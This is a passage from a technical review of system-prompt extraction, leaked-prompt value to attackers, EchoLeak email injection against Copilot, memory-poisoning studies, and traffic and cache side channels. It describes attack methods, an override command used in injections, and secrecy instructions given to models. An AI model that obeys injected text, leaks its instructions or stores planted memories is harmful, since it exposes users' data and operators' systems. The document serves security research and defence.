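Several results suggest that some answers counted as extractions did not come from a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, although a typical product's prompt would prevent that mistake by stating who made the assistant. Zheng and colleagues attribute the confusion to training on other companies' model outputs, which would mean those answers came from the weights. One model, StepFun's Step3, named three different developers depending on the approach, yet it passed with a consistency score of 0.770. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document to share,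 and passed with 0.874. The denial proves little by itself, since a model can deny having a prompt that it does have, but the researchers would still have needed independent evidence of a prompt before counting the answer as an extraction.

The result for all 41 is therefore best read as a measure of how consistently models describe themselves. The paper may well be right that operators should treat their prompts as effectively public, but the few comparisons with known text are better evidence for this than the 100% figure.

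### Longer prompts and hidden outputs

Li and colleagues set the system prompts themselves, so they had the originals to compare with what leaked. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were character descriptions about 100 tokens long. The second and third levels added output formats, tools and multi-step logic, and the fourth added defences against extraction. The most complex were real prompts from commercial services, some of 4,000 tokens or more. A simple attack recovered less at each higher level, on all five measures they plotted.

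They also tested what happens when the user sees only part of the output. In their notation, slightly adapted, an observer sees

*y* = *f*(*M*(*w*, *s*, *c*))

where *M* here stands for everything the model writes and *f* for whatever the product does to that text before showing it. For a plain chatbot *f* changes nothing. An agent may hide its reasoning and tool calls and show only a final answer or an action on a screen. When the researchers removed everything except the final answer, the simple attack recovered less, and similarity fell most clearly.

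Their own attack, ExtraHerO, rebuilds a prompt section by section and adjusts its queries to what it has learned. To judge it, they added a measure called structural keyword matching. They listed the terms in the real prompt that name the system's identity, subject matter, operations and limits, and calculated

recall = |*K*(*s*) ∩ *K*(*ŝ*)| / |*K*(*s*)|

where *K*(*s*) is the set of keywords in the real prompt and *K*(*ŝ*) the set in the extracted one. Across the chatbot prompts ExtraHerO averaged 75.07% similarity but only 30.89% keyword recall. The best of the five earlier attacks reached 62.57% on similarity, and a different one reached 19.96% on recall.

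The researchers then attacked six agents that read the screen to operate a phone, browser or desktop computer. These agents could reveal their prompts only through their actions, such as typing into a page.

| Agent | Similarity | Keyword recall |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 82.49% | 76.92% |
| Agent-S | 86.80% | 34.62% |
| AppAgent | 82.50% | 33.33% |
| BrowserUse | 86.19% | 26.67% |
| UFO | 79.32% | 17.07% |
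| SeeAct | 77.98% | 4.00% |

Similarity varies by less than nine percentage points across the six agents, while recall ranges from almost zero to more than three quarters. Li and colleagues attribute SeeAct's result to its very wordy tool descriptions. The extraction captured the main logic in a compact form but missed most of the detail. The recall figures may also be based on few keywords. Finding 10 of 13 keywords would give 76.92%, and finding one of 25 would give 4%, so a few keywords could change an agent's position in the table.

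These low figures do not mean that agents generally protect their prompts well. 凤凰网's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (2026) describes a study of six AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, in which prompts leaked through tool calls rather than the chat. The extracted text had a similarity of 0.891 to 0.958 to the reference prompts, while none of nine earlier methods reached 0.70. The models had become good at refusing direct requests in conversation, but that did not prevent leaks through tool calls. An agent that hides its conversation may still expose a great deal if an outsider can read what it sends to a tool. The two studies used different agents, models and attacks, so their results do not contradict each other, but an operator should not take either set of numbers as typical.

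### How the measure changes the verdict

Older studies often measured leakage by counting overlapping words. Li and colleagues give an example of how badly this can fail. Their target instruction tells an agent to access a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One supposed extraction tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks, while another gives the correct instruction in a different format and vocabulary. On ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest sequence of words two texts share, the instruction to refuse scores 84 out of 100 and the correct one scores 27.

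Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better, but it also rises when two texts merely share a subject. In the tests on the six agents, the simplest attack recovered no keywords, yet its similarity scores ranged from 52.60% to 62.86%. A score of 60% can therefore mean the attacker learned little beyond what kind of product the agent was.

Keyword recall corrects for this but does not penalise invented text. In one of the paper's examples, ExtraHerO extracted the prompt of a warehouse stock bot with 100% recall but added duties that the real prompt never mentions, including quality control and regulatory compliance. An attacker with only the extracted text could not tell the real rules from the invented ones.

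These differences matter most when researchers judge a defence. The cheapest is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to keep its instructions secret. Three studies tested a version of it:

| Study and target | Measure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, four models | Average similarity | 0.719 | 0.676 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | Similarity | 81.41% | 72.64% |
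| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | Keyword recall | 49.90% | 14.60% |
| Das and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Prompts recovered at 0.9 similarity or more | 29% to 80% | 0% |
| Das and colleagues, Gemma-2 | Prompts recovered at 0.9 similarity or more | 68% to 89% | 65% to 75% |

The last two rows come from *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025), which tested older models with three sets of prompts. The ranges in these rows cover those sets and three attacks.

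Zheng and colleagues call the plain instruction ineffective, since it reduced similarity by only 6% on average and raised it slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues measured an 11% fall in similarity, which would support much the same verdict. But in the same experiment keyword recall fell by 71%. The defended model still gave away roughly what its job was, but far fewer of the specific terms. With a similarity of 72.64%, the defended result would pass a threshold of 0.7 and fail one of 0.9. (The studies used different embedding models, so their scales may not match exactly.)

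Das and colleagues used one threshold throughout, so the measure alone does not explain why the instruction stopped every extraction on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but few on Gemma-2, a much smaller open-weight model. A secrecy instruction works only to the extent that the model follows it. The zero success rates on the GPT models do not rule out partial leaks, because an extraction with a similarity of 0.89 would count as a complete failure. For each model and set of prompts, the paper reports the same success rate under this defence for all three attacks, which suggests that Das and colleagues may have reported one measurement three times.

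The test by Zheng and colleagues can overstate leakage. They built their test prompts from material extracted from the same models, so the prompts consisted largely of general principles and refusal rules that a model might list anyway. A model could therefore produce similar text by accurately describing its ordinary behaviour, without revealing the prompt. This may help explain why a longer instruction describing all the known types of attack reduced similarity by only 18.4%. It also weakens the paper's argument that, because every score stayed above 0.5, no defence gave complete protection.

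Li and colleagues point out that the attacks they tested were not designed to overcome a defence, so an attacker who adapted to the secrecy instruction might recover more. The instruction also does little to stop an attacker from inferring the prompt's contents from ordinary answers. Two of the earlier attacks they tested rely mainly on such inference, and both did slightly better with the instruction in place, although neither recovered more than 8% of the keywords.

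Software outside the model can enforce secrecy more strictly than an instruction can. Das and colleagues tested a filter that compares each response with the system prompt and blocks those that contain all of it or a long enough piece. The filter cut the extraction success rate to 2% or less on the two GPT models and to at most 21% on Gemma-2, far lower than with the instruction. In the worst case, with Llama-3, 32% of extractions still succeeded. The filter checks for matching text, so a paraphrase can pass through it, and most of what JustAsk recovered was paraphrase.

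An operator should choose a measure based on what the prompt contains. Exact copying matters to a company that regards the wording as its property. A company worried about attackers should care more about tool names and rules, which keyword recall captures better, or about how much the text helps a later attack, which Li and colleagues also measured. None of these averages is suitable for a password or an access key. Such a secret may take up only one line of a 4,000-token prompt, so even a very low or nearly perfect score doesn't show whether it leaked. Zheng and colleagues originally planted such secrets in their test prompts but dropped them because they proved impractical to extract and rarely appear in real products. Their similarity scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often a key would leak.

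## What a leaked system prompt adds to an attack

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends mainly on what the operator wrote in it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and categorized the contents of the 1,064 prompts that leaked. All of them described the application's task and operating rules. Only 5.1% contained details of tools and workflows, 1.6% (about 17 applications) contained access secrets such as API keys, and 0.8% contained internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. Some prompts also contained private documents or a developer's home address, and disclosing these is harmful in itself.

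### Credentials, rules and descriptions in one prompt

An online furniture shop might have a support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and book deliveries. The agent's system prompt might contain an API key for the delivery company, a rule that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval, and an instruction to refund broken items under $60 without asking for a photo.

If the shop's system prompt contains a key for the delivery company, an attacker who reads the leaked prompt can use the key to call the company directly, bypassing every check at the shop's tool boundary. The delivery company's server can still refuse anything outside the key's scope, so a key that only permits tracking can't be used to redirect a parcel. The shop can also cancel the key once it learns of the leak. Yang and colleagues found a real case in a popular travel-planning application, whose developer had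 put a key for the mapping service Amap into the prompt so that the agent could plan routes.

Zheng and colleagues had found planted secrets impractical to extract, but a more persistent attacker can often extract them. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character string in the system prompt and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher obtained the string at least once from 296 of 363 models. The prompt did not present the string as a password or key, so the result does not show how well the models would guard a real one.

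An attacker who has read the $100 refund limit in the prompt knows which instruction to make the model break. If the agent's token permits refunds of any size, nothing else enforces the limit. If the payment service itself rejects refunds over $100 without a manager's confirmation, the attempt fails even when the model breaks the rule. The service would still pay a $90 refund that the shop doesn't owe.

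An attacker can also break such a rule without a leak. Serpa and colleagues recall a car dealership's sales bot that agreed in 2023 to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The vendor then withdrew the bot. A leaked prompt saves the attacker from having to discover the rules, but it does not show which ones are also enforced by software.

Knowing about the photo exception helps an attacker predict the agent's behaviour. A customer can falsely report a $55 lamp as broken, and the agent will pay because it is following its instructions correctly, with no prompt injection needed. An external check could still block a refund for an order that doesn't exist, a second refund for the same lamp, or a payment to a different card. It could catch the lie only with independent evidence, such as a damage report from the delivery company.

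Tool descriptions can also help attackers. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, in which attackers could use the logic in a leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and extract configuration files. The prompt revealed the weakness, but the flaw was in the tool, and strictly limiting which files the tool could read would have removed it.

### Measuring the gain

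Li and colleagues, whose extraction attack ExtraHerO appeared in the previous section, also measured how much an extracted prompt helps a later attack. They call the gain adversarial utility:

*U*(*ŝ*) = ASR(*ŝ*) − ASR(none)

where ASR is the attack success rate, *ŝ* is the extracted prompt, and "none" means that the attacker has no prompt. A utility of 20 percentage points means that 20 more attempts in every hundred succeed. In the furniture shop, stealing the delivery key would not count towards *U*, because an attacker with the key no longer needs to influence the model.

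In the chatbot test, the researchers gave GPT-4o their 150 system prompts and used prompt injection to try to make it print a harmless phrase. They repeated the test with the text recovered by each of six extraction methods. The table compares the results with how closely each method reproduced the real prompts.

| Source of the extracted prompt | Similarity to the real prompt | Keyword recall | Attack success rate | Adversarial utility, in points |
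|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 41.01% | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
| PRSA | 62.57% | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Direct requests | 49.82% | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| RememberTheStart | 60.90% | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 58.53% | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
| ExtraHerO | 75.07% | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

The paper's text does not match these numbers. It gives the improvement from the worst-performing method as 6.67%, but the table implies about 27 points. According to the abstract, ExtraHerO improves adversarial utility by an average of 6.0%, which matches its lead over T-GPS rather than its gain over having no prompt.

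Each success rate in the table equals a whole number of successes out of 150, which suggests one attempt per system prompt. If so, the standard error of the difference between the top two methods is about five points, and ExtraHerO's six-point lead could easily be chance. The 27-point gap between having no prompt and having the weakest extraction is too large to attribute to chance.

### Leaked text or different wording

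The leaked text may not explain all of the large gap between the two arms, because the injected instructions were also worded differently. In the arm without the prompt, the injection included an explicit command to disregard earlier instructions, a familiar form of attack that models may have learned to resist. The injection in the other arm left out that command and framed the request differently.

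The output2prompt row suggests that the wording mattered a good deal. Its extractions contained only 0.34% of the real keywords on average, yet the attack succeeded three times as often with them as without a prompt. The extracted text may still have conveyed something about the chatbot's general subject. But if output2prompt is a rough substitute for the missing control, the new wording and the mere presence of prompt-like text account for about 27 of ExtraHerO's 63 points, and the better content accounts for about 36. A proper test would keep the wording fixed and compare no extra text, an unrelated prompt of similar length, the extracted prompt and the real one.

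A more faithful extraction did not always lead to a more successful attack, either. PRSA ranked second on similarity but second from last on attack success, while T-GPS recovered about half as many keywords as RememberTheStart and had slightly higher attack success. Across the six methods, the rank correlation with attack success is 0.83 for keyword recall and 0.60 for similarity. These correlations fit the earlier argument that recall is the better measure for a company worried about attackers, but six methods are too few to settle the question.

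Li and colleagues say that poor extractions still produce decent results because an attack needs only a few critical constraints from the prompt and can work despite errors in the rest. This is plausible, but the change of wording would also produce this pattern.

### Agents that operate a screen

The researchers then tested the six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. In this scenario, the attacker runs a website and wants to stop visitors' agents from finishing their tasks. The extracted prompt generally made the attack more successful, except on BrowserUse, where success fell. Li and colleagues chart the six rates but do not discuss them individually. Their abstract gives an average improvement of 30.5% on agents, but if they calculated it the same way as the chatbot figure, it measures ExtraHerO's lead over another extraction method.

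The wording differed between the arms here too. The injection written without the leaked prompt gave a general order, while the other named a specific action from the agent's tools. This is less of a problem than in the chatbot test, because the leak supplies the action's name, which an attacker would otherwise have to guess. Another arm using guessed names of common actions would have measured the leak's value more exactly.

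For BrowserUse, the researchers add that an attacker could use the leaked tool description to interrupt the agent in another way. That may be true, but they chose this alternative after seeing the first attack do worse. The alternative shows that a partial leak can suggest further attacks, but it does not make the original result a success.

An authorisation layer would probably not stop this kind of disruption. Every agent needs to be able to end a task, so the operator has to permit the action that causes the harm. The operator could have the harness ask the user to confirm before the agent abandons unfinished work, but this would interrupt the user more often.

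### Other evidence on what attackers gain

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how someone might use a leaked prompt to attack coding agents, although it does not measure how much the prompt itself adds to the attack. The researchers built simulated versions of five coding agents from their leaked prompts and ran them on Claude 4 Sonnet. They placed the injection in a malicious tool's description and tried to make the agent run a harmful command, whatever its user had asked for. They argue that an attacker who knows the agent's internal prompt (the system prompt and tool definitions) can target specific weaknesses instead of guessing.

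The attack succeeded 70% of the time on average after the researchers refined it on two practice queries, and 87% after eight. Their baseline method averaged 50%. The gap between the attack and the baseline doesn't measure adversarial utility, because the two may differ in more than their use of the prompt. The attacker must also be able to add a tool to the agent's environment, so an operator who allows only approved tools would block the attack before the model read the tool's description.

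Smaller details seem to help an attacker less. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested injections that named the user and the model. Correct names raised the success rate by 4.1%, while wrong guesses lowered it slightly. Invented details in an extracted prompt could therefore make an attack less likely to succeed, which would be another reason not to expect every extraction to help.

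GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are old models, and newer ones may better resist attacks both with and without the leaked prompt. Adversarial utility could then shrink to a few percentage points and still matter. In the earlier office assistant example, it is only 1.9 points, yet over 100 attempts the leak makes an unlikely success probable. The difference between single-attempt success rates doesn't show this, so studies should report both rates along with the difference.

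### The case for keeping prompts secret

Researchers who want to protect system prompts usually give two reasons. *Prompt Leakage effect and mitigation strategies for multi-turn LLM Applications* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes leakage as a threat to intellectual property and as "adversarial reconnaissance", meaning information that helps an attacker prepare. The intellectual property concern applies even if a leak makes no attack easier, since a competitor could copy the product, but the reconnaissance concern depends on how useful the prompt is to an attacker.

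Researchers are working on both detecting and preventing system prompt extraction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) points out that several messages in a conversation can together provide evidence of an extraction attempt even when each looks harmless alone. A detector that examined only single messages could miss such an attempt.

Yang and colleagues studied why written secrecy instructions fail. About 52% of the applications that leaked had included one, which suggests how many developers rely on them, though it doesn't measure how much the instructions helped. The researchers found that as a model begins its answer, it gives less weight to the secrecy instruction and more to the attacker's request, which they call attention drift. Their defence, AREA, keeps the model's attention on the instruction by adding a soft prompt after it, which is a short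 sequence of learned vectors in place of words. AREA matched the best earlier defences at preventing leaks and improved usability by more than 33% on average compared with two of them. It is designed for platform operators, who typically have access to the weights. A company that rents a closed model would probably depend on the provider to install it.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends storing instructions as protected configuration, rather than in prompts the model could reproduce, and limiting who can read them. This works for rules that ordinary software can apply, such as the shop's refund limit, but not for instructions about tone or judgement, which the model has to read in order to follow.

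Vendors disagree about how serious a leak is. After Yang and colleagues reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave bounty acknowledgements. The other four vendors recognised the risk but assigned no formal severity.

Better secrecy would reduce the number of leaks, but a defence that only makes the extracted text less complete may achieve little. T-GPS recovered about a tenth of the keywords, and the attack using its text succeeded 70.67% of the time. PRSA recovered less than 5% of the keywords, and the attack using its text succeeded 52.67% of the time. Both results come from the chatbot test, so the change of wording may explain part of them, but they give an operator reason to doubt that the danger falls in proportion to how much of the prompt is extracted.

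### OWASP's position and Kerckhoffs's principle

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Critical controls, such as privilege separation and authorisation checks, "must not be delegated to the LLM". According to OWASP, the real risk is what a leaked prompt exposes, such as a stored password or a permission rule that no software enforces, rather than the disclosure itself. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application.

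OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers tool definitions, developer instructions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. It moved from seventh to eighth. Its position reflects expert opinion more than incident frequency, because a community vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter.

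The new edition keeps the main advice. Developers should assume that an attacker can discover the hidden context, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that this context should never be the sole control for authorisation. But the edition also treats exposure as something that strengthens other attacks, because an attacker who knows the agent's logic can make prompt injection more targeted, and one who knows its tools has more targets. This gives more weight to reconnaissance than the 2025 entry did, and the measurements of adversarial utility support the change.

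OWASP's advice applies Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, to language models. The principle is that a system should remain secure even when an opponent knows its design. Only the key needs to stay secret, because a stolen key is much easier to replace than a whole system. In the furniture shop, the refund rule and the photo exception are part of the design. The delivery company's API key is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, so it should not be in the same text as the design.

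The principle allows a design to be kept private as an additional obstacle. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that language models violate the principle unless an organisation builds them in-house and fully understands them, because good security does not allow black boxes. That seems to add a separate demand, that the operator understand the model. An operator may be unable to explain a model's behaviour and still know that the payment service will reject a refund over $100. But if the only limit on refunds is a sentence in the prompt, the arrangement is unsound even if the operator fully understands the model.

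OWASP has the better argument on security. An operator cannot recall a leaked prompt, may not know that it has leaked, and can get the most important protection from checks that work whether or not it has. Keeping the prompt private is reasonable if doing so takes little effort or the text has commercial value, but the operator should be able to accept the consequences of publishing it.

### Developers that publish their prompts

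Like xAI and OpenAI, Anthropic publishes some of its prompts by choice, starting with those for its Claude apps in August 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* called this a first among AI providers and gave transparency as the reason, but warned that malicious users might find ways around the instructions. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that the company wanted to show how its models work in practice. Alastair Paterson, head of the data protection company Harmonic Security, thought Anthropic probably also wanted to present itself as the market leader in transparency and responsible governance.

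As of September, Anthropic still published current and past versions of its consumer prompts, but not the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which the apps use in some chats with web search turned off. Agents built through Claude's programming interface don't receive that prompt, so an attacker can learn little from it about the instructions their developers have written.

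## What an agent's working context reveals and how it is manipulated

An attacker who has read an agent's system prompt still doesn't know what the agent is working on. That information is in the working context, whose parts differ in how long they last and who can write to them. Products vary, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Part of the working context | How long it usually lasts | Who can write to it |
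|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Until the session ends or the harness shortens the history | The user and the model |
| Retrieved documents | The same, though the agent may fetch them again later | Whoever wrote or edited the document |
| Stored memory | Across sessions, until a person or program deletes or rewrites it | The model or a separate memory program, drawing on anything the agent has read |
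| Tool descriptions | As long as the tool stays connected | The tool's owner |
| Tool results | Until the session ends or the harness shortens the history | The tool's owner, and anyone whose text the tool returns |
| Pending plans | Until the model finishes or revises them | The model |
| Reasoning | Often only the current turn or task | The model |

Outsiders usually can't write an agent's plans or reasoning directly. But the model derives both from everything else it reads, so a misleading document can change them.

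### Reading the context and writing to it

An attacker who can read the working context learns *c*, which a thief with only the weights and the system prompt still lacks. Often the attacker could guess the agent's next action from *c* alone. If an employee has just asked the office assistant to send the draft budget to the head of finance, the next step is obvious. Reading the context can also do harm by itself, because it may contain salaries, customer records or private messages.

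Writing to the context can change the agent's next action. An outsider can do this without seeing the rest of the context, although seeing it would help them choose what to write.

To read someone else's context, an attacker normally has to break into the user's computer or the servers of the operator or provider, or infer the contents from indirect traces. Adding text to it often requires no break-in, because an agent that summarises an inbox has to read whatever arrives, and anyone can send an email. Agents that search the web, review strangers' code or answer support tickets also read text that outsiders can write. An operator can limit the sources, but an agent that read only trusted text couldn't do many of the jobs people want agents for.

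Injected text can also make an agent disclose the rest of its context, so an attacker with only write access to that context may learn what else it contains.

### EchoLeak

This happened in EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft disclosed it on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which says that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and no action from the victim.

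Copilot could read the user's OneDrive and SharePoint files and Teams messages because its job includes answering questions about them. It could also read the user's email. According to Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, an attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieved the email into its context, followed the instructions, gathered internal data and sent it to the attacker's server through its output. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the user didn't have to open the email, although the user did have to ask Copilot something.

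An access check based on identity and resource would have approved each read, because the mailbox and the files belonged to the same user. Neither read alone disclosed anything to an outsider. The harm came from putting an outsider's text and the company's data in one context from which data could also leave the company.

EchoLeak was partly an ordinary software flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) attributes the attack to "a lack of isolation between trust boundaries", but adds that it also got past a restriction on outgoing content. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that Microsoft classified the flaw as a form of injection, the family that includes SQL injection.

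Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw without any action by customers. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

### Manipulated memory

The EchoLeak email could take effect only when Copilot retrieved it. But if an agent has long-term memory, text it reads once can influence later sessions, even after the original document is gone. An early study, *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, describes MINJA, an attack that plants false records using only ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that MINJA stored its text over 95% of the time and achieved its goal over 70% of the time on most datasets, but argues that the tests largely used idealised conditions.

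Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used a more demanding design. Their attacker controls one document that the user shares with an assistant, and has no access to the weights, the system prompt, the memory or any later conversation. The document tries to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. The attack succeeds only if the system stores the memory, later retrieves it and then acts on it, so the overall chance is

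P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

The study tested six models with 700 pairs of documents and goals. The table covers the 200 pairs whose goal was to change what an agent does, such as how it uses a tool. In these tests, the model itself decided what to store.

| Model | False memory stored | Acted on, if retrieved for a related task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
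| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

For related tasks, the retrieval rate was 94% to 98%. Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives about 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's own end-to-end estimates range from 3.0% to 66.0% across the models for related agent tasks and never exceed 5% for unrelated ones.

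When tried by hand on commercial products, the attack also planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude. These tests used attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so they show that real products are vulnerable but not how often a new attack would work.

The design of an agent's memory system matters as well as its model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious passage to a tool result in an agent's first session and tracked it through five open-source memory systems. The agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, then went on to ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In a second round, another model refined the passage using a description of the memory system and feedback from simulated runs.

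| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, refined text | Runs with at least one affected task, refined text | Success in the first session, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 71% | 19% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 67% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 40% | 10% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 30% | 4% |

Graphiti stored the plain passage in some form in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which can omit the malicious text. Letta retrieved the refined passage only slightly more often than the plain one, but the agent obeyed the refined passage far more often after retrieval. Knowledge of the memory system may have helped the refining model, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the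 effect of repeated trial and error.

The passage could also spread, because when an agent obeyed it, the memory system sometimes recorded the new action too. Later searches then found several memories that supported the same action. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes a malicious instruction look like an established requirement.

These tests began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the passage affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But a low rate per task can add up over a long run, and with Memora, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task.

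*MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories made ten agents give the attacker's target answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Without them, the same agents got at least 91% of tasks right, so ordinary quality tests wouldn't have revealed the weakness. Memories that came from tools or other agents did more damage than those that came from the user.

Defences against false memories still work unevenly. Pulipaka and colleagues first told the assistants not to form memories from outside content, but on goals about general behaviour, GPT-5.5 still stored the false memory 94.6% of the time. Using a program to refine the instructions through repeated testing cut this to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% once the attack adapted to them. For Kimi K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Detection looks more promising. After as few as 125 training examples, simple classifiers that read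 a model's internal computations separated poisoned documents from clean ones very well, but running them requires access to the model's weights.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can learn something about the context without access to the model or an account. Encryption hides the content of a message but roughly preserves its length:

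size of encrypted message = size of original + constant

A chatbot that streams its answer sends it in many small pieces as the model generates the text. The sizes and timing of those pieces depend on the answer, and therefore on the question.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, in encrypted traffic from 28 models. On 17 of them, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on this topic with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one.

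That projection goes beyond the data. The main dataset had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,900, which would mean two or three false alarms for every sensitive conversation. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding to each piece, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy messages. On GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect, each fix lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes current versions of the attack impractical.

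Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they pause for tools and return files, images and code. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this traffic to identify which of 50 agents a person was using, with 86.7% accuracy, and what kind of activity the agent was doing, with 94.1% accuracy. They then inferred people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

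Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to infer the task from the agents' traffic. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly 85% to 86% of the time in the main test, and 67% to 78% of the time when it had only one agent's traffic. Without any size information, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide the task.

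These conditions were easy for the observer. Every agent ran the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only had to choose among ten known answers. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated in a way that wasn't in its training data. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for its usable runs, 2,838 in one place and 3,970 in another.

If traffic reveals that a law firm's agent is analysing a contract, that may be a serious breach of confidence. But an observer can predict little about what the agent will do next, because the traffic doesn't show which contract it is or who will receive the result.

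### Shared caches

Providers save computing power by storing the intermediate results for the start of a prompt. If a later request begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and replies faster. When customers share this cache, one of them can send a text and time the reply to test whether another customer recently sent the same text.

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight and found that seven of those, including OpenAI, shared at least one model's cache among all customers. OpenAI's shared cache was for a model that compares texts, not its chat model. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing.

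Major providers now describe narrower limits on cache sharing. OpenAI does not share prompt caches between organisations, Microsoft's *Prompt caching* rules out sharing between Azure subscriptions, and Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* confines the cache for Claude models to one project. Someone in the same organisation may still be able to detect a match. Cache entries can also outlast the task. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default in its managed agents, OpenAI for at least 30 minutes, and Microsoft for up to 24 hours with an optional setting.

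Companies that run their own model servers have to separate users themselves. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the delay before the first token on one common setup and found that a cached prompt cut it from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. The proposed fix changes the label under which the server files each stored result:

label = *H*(*σ*, text)

where *H* is a function that turns its input into a short fingerprint and *σ* is a secret value specific to each customer. Two customers who send the same text then get different labels, so neither can find the other's entry. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, already offers such a setting. Addagada estimates that separating only the private part of each prompt would keep 93% of the speed gain when customers share a long opening. That estimate is an extrapolation, and Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. It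 also doesn't cover caches that match requests by meaning instead of exact text.

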